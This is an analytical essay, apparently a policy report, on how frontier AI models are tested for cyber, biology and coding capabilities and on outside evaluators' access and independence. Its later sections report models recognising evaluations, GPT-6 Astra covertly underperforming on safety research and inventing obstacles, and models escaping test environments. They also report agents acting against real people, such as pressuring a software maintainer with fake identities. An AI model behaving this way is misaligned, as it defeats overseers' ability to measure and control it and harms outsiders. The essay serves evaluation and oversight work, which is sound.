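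Other differences from real networks could have made the test harder or easier. Zero Energy is small, has no real users and, unlike most organisations, doesn't rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. Cloud services would give an attacker different defences to overcome, but real companies also have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacks, such as forgotten servers and employees who reuse passwords. AISI also thought better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

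AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. The result doesn't contradict Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, because Zero Energy had a setup error and a missing protection. But a water company deciding whether to bring forward a security upgrade doesn't need to settle what counts as hardened, because its own network is probably easier to break into than Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

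### What an undefended range leaves out

Zero Energy's computers ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts. Attacks typically took 15 hours, so a company with overnight staff might have disconnected the first compromised machine long before an attack finished.

How much a test range's lack of defenders matters depends on how well the target's staff respond to attacks. In August 2026 CISA described simulated attacks by its own red team on a water facility and a government organisation. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the team got into both. The water facility quickly detected and blocked the intruders, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A range without defenders is therefore a fair imitation of the government organisation but not of the water facility.

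An undefended range also doesn't penalize a model for being detected. In Irregular's tests of short individual exercises, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On exercises in evading detection, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. The large gap between them on Zero Energy might therefore have been smaller with competent defenders on the network.

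Recent real attacks are consistent with this. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the British cyber agency's account of AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of those the agency saw. The agency warned that future tools might be harder to detect.

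Those victims had much less protection than the fictional company in Zero Energy. AISI's older, weakly defended 32-step range was more like them, and Mythos Preview had completed it by April. A defender who looked only at the hardest test would have concluded that the danger was still some way off. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), several models that escaped their tests over the summer also entered real systems by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

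Records of attacks can't replace tests, because the records arrive late and measure different things. On 22 September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the agency announced the marked rise in attacks since September. The statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using old flaws. Anyone who waited for clear evidence of harm would still have lost about two months.

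Adding defenders to a cyber range would make its results more realistic but harder to interpret, because a low score could mean a weak attacker or a very good defender. Testers could report both how far the model gets when nobody responds and how far it gets when a responder isolates any machine within an hour of a serious alert on it. A hospital, for example, could then look at the result that better matches its own staffing.

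Making a test realistic can also make it dangerous. The AISI agents that acted against real people in July had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluation work. These precautions were necessary, but a model that fails a test with restricted internet access might have passed with unrestricted access.

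### Kimi K3 and the advance warning a score can give

Test scores are often more useful for comparing models than for predicting damage. If every model attacks the same undefended network, the lack of defenders distorts every result, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The British and American testing centres made such a comparison in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and four days before the company was due to publish the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step range in one of 10 attempts after the evaluators gave it initial access to the network, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

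The centres also used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can develop a complete exploit. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's overall score apparently reflects partial progress, which could help a skilled attacker who can finish the exploit but would help a beginner much less.

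AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The headline that the model was well behind its rivals was also accurate, but AISI's conclusion about attacks was more important for a small business, because an attacker can still do harm with a model that is behind the best American one.

Rankings also depend on a model's harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and a way to keep track of a long job. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap. A ranking made without a good harness may therefore soon be out of date, especially for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, they can keep improving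 its tools and training it further, so a score from its first week is better treated as a minimum.

AISI based its July estimate that the leading open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to seven months on comparisons like these. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that Moonshot's next model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest range.

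If the lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to solve Zero Energy between about January and April 2027, four to seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release. The forecast is rough, because the lag has changed before and AISI tested the Astra models under particular conditions. But a date like this is more useful to a hospital than a percentage, because it indicates roughly when attackers may have the same ability without a developer's safeguards.

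### Biology: answering questions and doing laboratory work

Biological tests range from exam questions to laboratory trials, and tests closer to real work have tended to show less danger.

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The better ones ask about practical problems rather than textbook facts. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped create, has 322 questions about what might have gone wrong in an experiment, many with images. Götting and colleagues reported in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025) that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the test. Both figures are old, and o3 is now far from the best model.

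This doesn't show that o3 was a better virologist than the experts, because the question writers had already picked out the relevant details and described them in words or pictures. A novice in a laboratory has to notice those details, ask about them, understand the answer and carry it out by hand. Testers can measure manual skill with practical exercises, but they need an uplift trial to learn whether a model makes a difference.

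Two trials published in 2026 gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biological problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also did better than experts with only the internet on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

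*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. Everyone attempted a series of harmless tasks that together resemble the work needed to produce a virus. The researchers decided in advance to judge the result mainly by how many people completed the core tasks. In the group with models, 5.2% did (about four of 77 people), compared with 6.6% of the group without (about five of 76).

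The study's other results leave open the possibility that models help novices. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On the task of growing cells, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models moderately reducing the chance of success and with models more than doubling it.

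So few people in either group completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If the models had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would still have found no statistically significant difference about 70% of the time. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in one summer, but weak evidence about whether they helped a few more novices become competent, which is what matters if one success could start an epidemic.

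A laboratory trial's results are also dated by the time they appear, because developers release stronger models while researchers recruit untrained novices, study them for eight weeks and analyse the results. Such trials can correct how people interpret question-set scores, but they will rarely finish in time to inform the release of a particular model, so developers have to rely on faster tests. A low score on a well-run question set is fairly reassuring, because a model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have. A high score is a reason to do more testing, since it doesn't show whether a person could use the answers.

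Both trials also studied novices, but the more dangerous user may be someone with a biology degree who lacks one specialised skill. A model could help that person a great deal by supplying the missing step, yet make no measurable difference to a beginner who fails at the first step. Testing for this effect would require volunteers with different levels of training, and much more care about what the tasks taught them.

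DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry test, is more like a question set than a trial. It has 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. If a job needed six correct answers in a row and a model's mistakes were independent, a model with 67% accuracy would get all six right about 9% of the time, and one with 50% accuracy less than 2% of the time. A chemist might notice and correct mistakes that a novice might miss.

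The test also examined whether the models would answer, and these results were worse. The models' judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts. They usually answered even when they had identified a potential for misuse, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. A developer can probably correct this behaviour more quickly than it can remove knowledge from a model. Neither accuracy nor willingness to answer measures uplift, because these results don't compare how people performed on a task with and without the model.

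Officials can compare a model's score on hacking tests with thousands of real attacks and revise their view of what the score means. They cannot do this for biological tests because there is no similar record of AI-assisted epidemics, so nobody can find out whether a model that scores 60% is ten times as dangerous as one that scores 40%, or no more dangerous.

### Coding: how long a task can a model finish?

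METR estimates how long skilled people take to complete each of its software tasks, usually by timing them, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding.

Suppose a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are then 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on two-hour tasks, 2 to 1 (67%) on four-hour tasks, 1 to 1 (50%) on eight-hour tasks, and 1 to 2 (33%) on 16-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. METR fits a curve of this general shape to a model's real successes and failures and reads the horizon from it.

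A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, though the model itself might finish in 20 minutes. This doesn't mean it can replace someone for a working day, because many jobs need a higher success rate.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval of 6 to 98 hours. That interval spans four doublings, or 28 months of progress at the original rate, so METR could not tell whether the model was roughly on the old trend or far ahead of it.

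The uncertainty was so large because METR was running out of hard tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model fails half the time requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. If it solves nearly everything, the curve depends on a handful of failures, and one badly written task can move the estimate by days. Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models are stronger than Opus 4.6, so the same tasks would give even less certain estimates for them. Longer tasks would help, but a task that takes a person a month is expensive to write and even more expensive to time. Today a time horizon is better evidence that a model has passed a certain task length than of how far it has passed it.

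METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most jobs, and a program can usually mark the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the company's best yet for software engineering, but also reports that earlier models sometimes treated a new instruction as a new goal and dropped the original request. A test whose instructions never change would not reveal that weakness or show whether a developer had fixed it.

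A controlled trial gave another reason for caution, at least about the tools of the time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models are much better now, so the 19% slowdown is of historical interest. The mistaken belief is more relevant, because AI developers sometimes judge how much AI speeds up their research by asking their staff.

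For AI research, a horizon of a day or more means that a model can take over substantial pieces of work, such as writing the code for an experiment or finding out why a training run failed. It does not show that the model can choose a worthwhile experiment, and it does not remove other delays. If a project needs 60 days of coding and 40 days of other work, including waiting for training runs to finish, AI that makes the coding ten times faster would cut the total from 100 days to 46, making the project a little more than twice as fast.

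If new models came out twice as often, outside testers would have half as long to test each one. The most direct evidence of such a speed-up would be the developer's records of how quickly it finishes projects and how much of the work still needs a person.

### Tests that models have outgrown or already seen

Cyber testers are running out of hard tasks too. In July, the leading American models averaged 76.2% in the tests of Kimi K3. Six weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI also tested it on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, where it scored 39.0%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology company noze. On a harder test, ExploitGym, it scored 42.4%.

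The fall from 100% to 39% has two likely explanations. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, or the model's training data may have included descriptions of the older flaws and perhaps the exploits themselves, in which case the 100% partly measures memory.

For some defenders, though, it hardly matters whether a model memorized an exploit or devised it. A company that takes six months to install updates is exposed to six-month-old flaws, and an attacker could use a model that has memorized how to exploit them. The 100% figure is more relevant to that company, and the 39% figure to one that updates promptly. A leaked test is much more misleading as a measure of whether a model could break into a system that nobody has attacked before.

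Testers can prevent models from recalling published flaws by using unpublished ones, but these are expensive. In July 2026 the testing company EquiStamp told Axios, for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that it had been approached to build a harder version of a popular cyber test using serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, 41 flaws, matching the number of exploit tasks in the Kimi K3 assessment, would cost about $2 million to $4 million, compared with $168 for a single GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

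A tester who buys a flaw must also decide whether to tell the software's maker, who could then repair it. The flaw would soon be public and no longer useful for testing, but keeping it secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. One frontier company suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. After this summer's accidents, that would be hard to justify without permission from the systems' owners.

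Zero Energy is an easier solution, because AISI combined ordinary software into a new network and let the models look for a route through it. But the network took AISI five months to build, and two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. AISI can add defenders, repair the setup error and make the network larger, but it may have to update the test again within months.

Private tests such as DualChem stay useful longer than public ones, but fewer outsiders can check the quality of their questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that when every model scores 95% on a public test, companies may be training their models on it. With a private test, readers have to trust the tester to write good questions instead of trusting the developer not to train on them.

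### Models that suspect a test or hold back

All of these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being evaluated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

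A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which is a serious problem for tests of how it tends to behave. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it suspected a test. However, a model might also deliberately fail a test of ability if it suspects it is being tested.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which presents evidence that GPT-6 Astra sometimes does worse work than it could without saying so. The paper reports that staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6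 Sol showed essentially no difference.

The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, although the shortfall had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

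OpenAI's experiment involved safety research, but tests of hacking or biology could easily raise similar doubts. Suppose a model could answer 64% of a set of dangerous biology questions, and a developer had set its threshold at 50%. If the model held back in the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra did, it would score 40%, and the developer would conclude that it was comfortably below the threshold.

There is little sign that GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on Zero Energy, where it succeeded in every completed run. Deliberate underperformance makes low scores less trustworthy, but it doesn't cast doubt on most high scores, because a model can't fake breaking into a well-built cyber range if the tester checks for cheating. Underperformance is especially worrying in biology, where developers rely on low scores for reassurance and have no record of real attacks to check them against.

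Reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works used to be a fairly good way for testers to look for such behaviour. AISI found that this method is becoming less dependable. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI doesn't think other methods can fully replace reading a model's reasoning yet.

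OpenAI's matched tasks suggest a partial remedy. A tester could present the same hacking exercise as an attack, a repair job and an ordinary programming problem, then compare the scores. The tester could also use a version of the model that the developer has trained to help with any request, or train the model further on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. A large difference would be good evidence that the lower score understated the model's ability. If the scores did not differ, the model might lack the ability, or it might have held back every time.

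## How much access outsiders need, and whether they can hold it safely

A tester can find out whether a model is capable of more than it shows in tests only if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse, or lets the tester train the model further. Outsiders with that access will miss fewer capabilities, but they also become a target for thieves and hostile governments. After the accidents of summer 2026, secure testing means containing the model as well as keeping thieves out.

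### Six kinds of access

A tester using the public interface can send the model requests and read its answers, like any customer. This is enough to find out whether the product refuses dangerous requests. It is a poor way to measure the model's full ability, because refusals hide what the model can do and usage limits may leave the tester with too few answers. Almost nothing can leak that customers can't already get. But if the tester has to wait until release day for access, the findings come too late to affect the release.

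A version without safeguards shows testers what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. AISI used such versions on its hardest cyber range. But the same version would help anyone else who got hold of it. Charnock and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper classifies the access outside evaluators get, give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses such a version to plan a cyberattack. The test records are also sensitive because they may contain dangerous answers.

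Visible reasoning helps a tester distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a lack of ability. If a model gets a laboratory question wrong, its reasoning may show that it misread an image, or that it reached the right answer but did not give it. But a competitor who obtained enough of this reasoning could use it to train its own model.

A tester who can tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) can estimate what a determined user might get from it with modest effort. The tuned copy may be more dangerous than the original, and the tester also learns which kind of training undoes the safeguards. *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, published by Compare the Cloud, describes a worse possibility, in which someone who can change a model's internals corrupts its behaviour permanently without setting off any alarm. Developers can avoid this by letting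 testers tune a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

Testers can use internal documents and interviews with staff to find out what the training data covered, how the company ran its own tests, and whether the model under test is the one the company plans to release. But the documents can also reveal design secrets and weak points in the company's security. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

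Finally, a tester who has the weights can run any experiment and examine what happens inside the model. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have this deeper access because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. The model's internal activity might show that it has recognised a test even when its written reasoning doesn't. But anyone who steals the weights has the whole model, and the developer can't recall the stolen copy.

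Testers don't need a copy of the weights for most of this work. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let a tester tune it or read some of its internal activity through a controlled interface. This can still leak a little information, though losing that is much less serious than losing the model itself. For example, researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its log-probabilities (its estimates of how likely each possible next word is).

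### What testers get today

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to one of the phrases that the EU's Code of Practice uses for "appropriate" access. In black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads answers, sometimes with the safeguards off and the reasoning visible. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities. White-box access lets the tester see the model's full internals and tune it.

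| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable | Phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | "more innovative" processes |

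These levels describe what a tester can use, whereas Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels describe how far readers can rely on an audit. The names in the last column are misleading, because "best practice" refers to the least access of the three. The developer would also usually decide whether an update was minor.

Evaluators have often had only black-box access and information about the model that they could not verify. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

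### What ten failed attempts can show

Suppose a model breaks into a network in 5% of attempts. The chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so most testers who stopped at ten runs would see no success. An attacker with 200 attempts would almost certainly get in, because the chance that they all fail is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

Ten failed attempts don't rule out a substantial success rate. A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts will fail all ten about one time in 20.

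A tester needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the 5% model succeed at least once. GPT-6 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest range typically took about 43 hours and cost about $430. At that rate, 59 runs would cost about $25,000, which many testers could afford, but doing them one after another would take 15 weeks. A tester working around the clock for one week would finish three runs and have an 86% chance of seeing no success. In four weeks, roughly the 20 business days in the EU Code, the tester would finish 15 runs and still have a 46% chance of seeing none succeed.

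A tester running ten attempts at once would finish all 59 in about 11 days. A developer can therefore help a tester more by raising the usage limits than by allowing a few more weeks, and this need not delay the release.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, with each having a 5% chance of success whatever happens in the others, but this is often untrue. Suppose a model can always get into one network in 20 and never into the other 19. Its average success rate is 5%, but an attacker who used it 200 times on one of the other 19 networks would fail every time. A mistake in the test's instructions can also make every run fail. Real attackers may succeed more often than calculated because they learn from their failures, or less often because a defender who notices one attempt may block the next.

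Agents can also help one another. In the July evaluation that went wrong at AISI, one agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. Testers can reduce such problems by using several targets and starting every run from a clean state.

### Access is not evidence

Brookings warned in September that access to a developer's operations is not in itself evidence. A tester with only a remote connection could learn much more from one well-designed exercise than a tester with the model's complete weights could learn by asking it textbook questions.

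Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading AI evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims the measurement supports. For example, a tester might have a model without safeguards for three weeks and report ten failed attempts to break into one network with one set of tools. If the attempts were independent, the result would support the claim that the model would succeed on that network less than about a quarter of the time with those tools. It wouldn't support the claim that the model can't break into company networks, however generous the access was.

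A model's success on a test is much easier to interpret than its failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a demonstrated ability as a lower bound on what the model can do. A tester with three days and black-box access might therefore prove that a model is dangerous, but would struggle to show that it is safe. Developers who want outsiders to confirm that a model falls short of a threshold should expect to give them more time and access than developers who accept that it has crossed one.

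Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people talk about verification as though the science were more advanced than it is. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Her argument is strongest for the risk of escape. Outsiders can at least watch a model break into a network, but more access would not settle what counts as "meaningful" help in biology.

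### RUSI's proposals for secure access

In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published the most detailed plan for giving outsiders safe access, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The report draws on three workshops and advice from 39 experts, including some from AI developers. It describes a standoff in which developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and evaluators lack the information they need to work well.

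They list seven kinds of security risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from its answers
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

A matrix then gives each of these risks a provisional severity rating under each of six types of access. Developers and evaluators can use the ratings to choose technical, procedural or contractual precautions, each of which the report assigns to developers, evaluators or both. The underlying principles come from ordinary computer security: people should get only the access they need, only for as long as they need it, and everyone should plan as if an intruder had already got in.

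Suppose a nonprofit needs to tune a model for two weeks to test its biological knowledge. The developer could create accounts for three named people, give them a separate copy of the model, record everything they do, and set the accounts to expire on the last day. The nonprofit would have to report a lost laptop or an employee's departure immediately. None of this requires new technology, but according to Compare the Cloud's account of the report, evaluators can keep their access indefinitely because the field has no standard way of ending it.

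RUSI also proposes that developers, evaluators and governments agree on common names for levels of access, adopt shared security standards, and revise both as threats and laws change. A common standard would particularly help small evaluators, who now have to negotiate separately with each developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers also appoint one person to deal with each evaluator, because supervising outsiders takes staff time, which may already be short.

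Google supported the project, and a developer might prefer a framework that treats outsiders mainly as a security risk. The report also gives developers duties, which addresses that concern fairly well. A bigger limitation is its scope, which excludes open models and testing by government regulators. Its seven risks mostly concern what people might do to a model or take from it. The workshops ended in December 2025, before the accidents of summer 2026, which happened because of what models did to other people.

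### When tests reached real systems

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar accidents. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits the three companies for reporting these cases but points out that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify them.

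OpenAI was running the Hugging Face test itself, so keeping outside testers away would not have prevented the incident. Better outside testing of the finished model would not have prevented it either, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point and argues for evaluators who work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo wants to do this work, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Embedded evaluators would still need the time and authority to read the logs, since OpenAI's own employees had access to them and noticed the problem too late.

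AISI had its accident in the same month and reported it in August. The institute ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI, 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

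Mythos 5 was therefore responsible for nine of the 10 runs, and AISI used it in 43 runs overall. Most of the actions belonged to one continuous line of activity, and the nine runs were not independent, so the resulting rate of about a fifth is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped. It had judged this acceptable for weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Faulty instructions in some runs also made it look to the agent as if the exercise could not be solved within the rules. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed.

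The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Three days is a long time for an agent to contact strangers, but AISI found the problem through its own monitoring and published a detailed account within weeks. OpenAI took much longer to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

While its riskiest cyber tests were paused, AISI made three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. New monitoring covers runs as they happen and can block actions that fall outside the test. Evaluation designs now have to limit in advance what a misbehaving model could do, and AISI committed to extra checks that the intended solution works. AISI could resume most of its evaluation work about nine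 weeks after the incident.

In a follow-up later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right standard, because in July the last barrier was a volunteer who read the code carefully, and a busier volunteer might not have done so.

OpenAI has said it will review how it handles outsiders' requests for internet access and when a test must stop, according to Paubox's *AI safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*. Developers have a reasonable interest in both. But by refusing internet access, a developer can keep testers from finding its model's full ability, so evaluators should report any refusal alongside their results.

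### Fewer testers or shared secure facilities?

One could conclude from the summer's events that fewer organisations should handle powerful models. If even AISI, with its own security team, took three days to notice a problem, a small nonprofit might take weeks. Each additional copy of a model without safeguards also increases the risk of theft.

But three of the four organisations known to have had such accidents were developers testing their own models. A ban on outside testing would have prevented only AISI's accident, and it would have removed people who might find dangers that developers miss. The accidents are a much better argument for running dangerous tests in fewer places. More people could then use each place, provided it was secure.

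A shared facility could give each visiting team a temporary account and a sealed network with copies of the websites and software that an agent needs. The facility's staff would watch every run and could stop it. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines, and a reviewer would remove working exploits from the results before the visitors took them home. For biology, qualified specialists could grade dangerous answers in a room that the answers never left. A university team that could not afford this security itself could then run tests now open only to a few organisations.

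Testers also need to keep their questions secret from developers, who could train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current methods of giving access don't adequately protect both sides. In August 2026 Google DeepMind described a possible solution in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), which reports a trial that used cryptographically secure environments to make tests of proprietary models more trustworthy. Charnock and colleagues note that such tools need to become more efficient before they can handle very large computations, and that secure enclaves, which are protected areas inside a computer, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

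Demand for secure access will probably grow because Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission independent audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, while the Transparency Coalition gives a date one year earlier. Auditors will need somewhere to examine private evidence, and building a separate secure site for each firm would be expensive.

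A shared facility is risky because everyone depends on it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while AISI's riskiest cyber tests were on hold, and if AISI had run the only facility, no outsider could have done such tests before the release. A break-in at a single site could also expose several developers' secrets at once, and its host could quietly favour some testers over others. Two or three facilities under different hosts, with published rules for admission, would cost more but reduce all these risks. Testers should also keep ordinary remote access for work that doesn't need a facility's protection, such as checking refusals.

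At least one facility should be outside the United States, although it would have no guarantee of receiving models to test. Kelly relays a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies released those models on 22 September, so even a British facility with perfect security could have had to wait until after the public release to test them.

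## Who pays, who chooses the tester, who publishes, and whether findings change decisions

A tester with excellent access to a model can still produce a misleading report. The tester may want the developer's business again, or the developer may have picked a team that was unlikely to find much. Someone may cut the worst findings before publication. Even if the report is accurate, the developer may do nothing about it.

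### Fees and repeat business

An evaluator that charges developers has few possible customers. If it has four clients who pay the same fee, losing one costs it a quarter of its income. It can keep a client happy without lying. For example, it can stop after ten failed attempts when it had the budget for sixty, or write "we found no evidence" where a stricter tester would have written "we could not tell". Each choice is defensible on its own, which makes the bias hard to prove.

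Credit-rating agencies face the same temptation when the companies they rate pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

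Refusing developers' fees removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give testers access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this led to the short testing windows and limited access that evaluators complain about. An evaluator funded by donations can keep operating if it loses a developer's goodwill, but it may have no unreleased model to test.

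### Who picks the tester, and the question

A developer can also pick a demanding tester and give it a narrow question. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered several dangers, and METR's two published reviews of it dealt with misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and automated research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the report's most serious disclosure was in another section. For about eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic had run contractors' chats without the filters meant to stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. METR could have done both reviews thoroughly without examining the missing filters.

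Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for an auditor who will accept easier ones. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. The waiting period would be difficult in a field this small, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned it at a developer. Disclosure would be much easier and could start immediately.

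### The Gujarat trial
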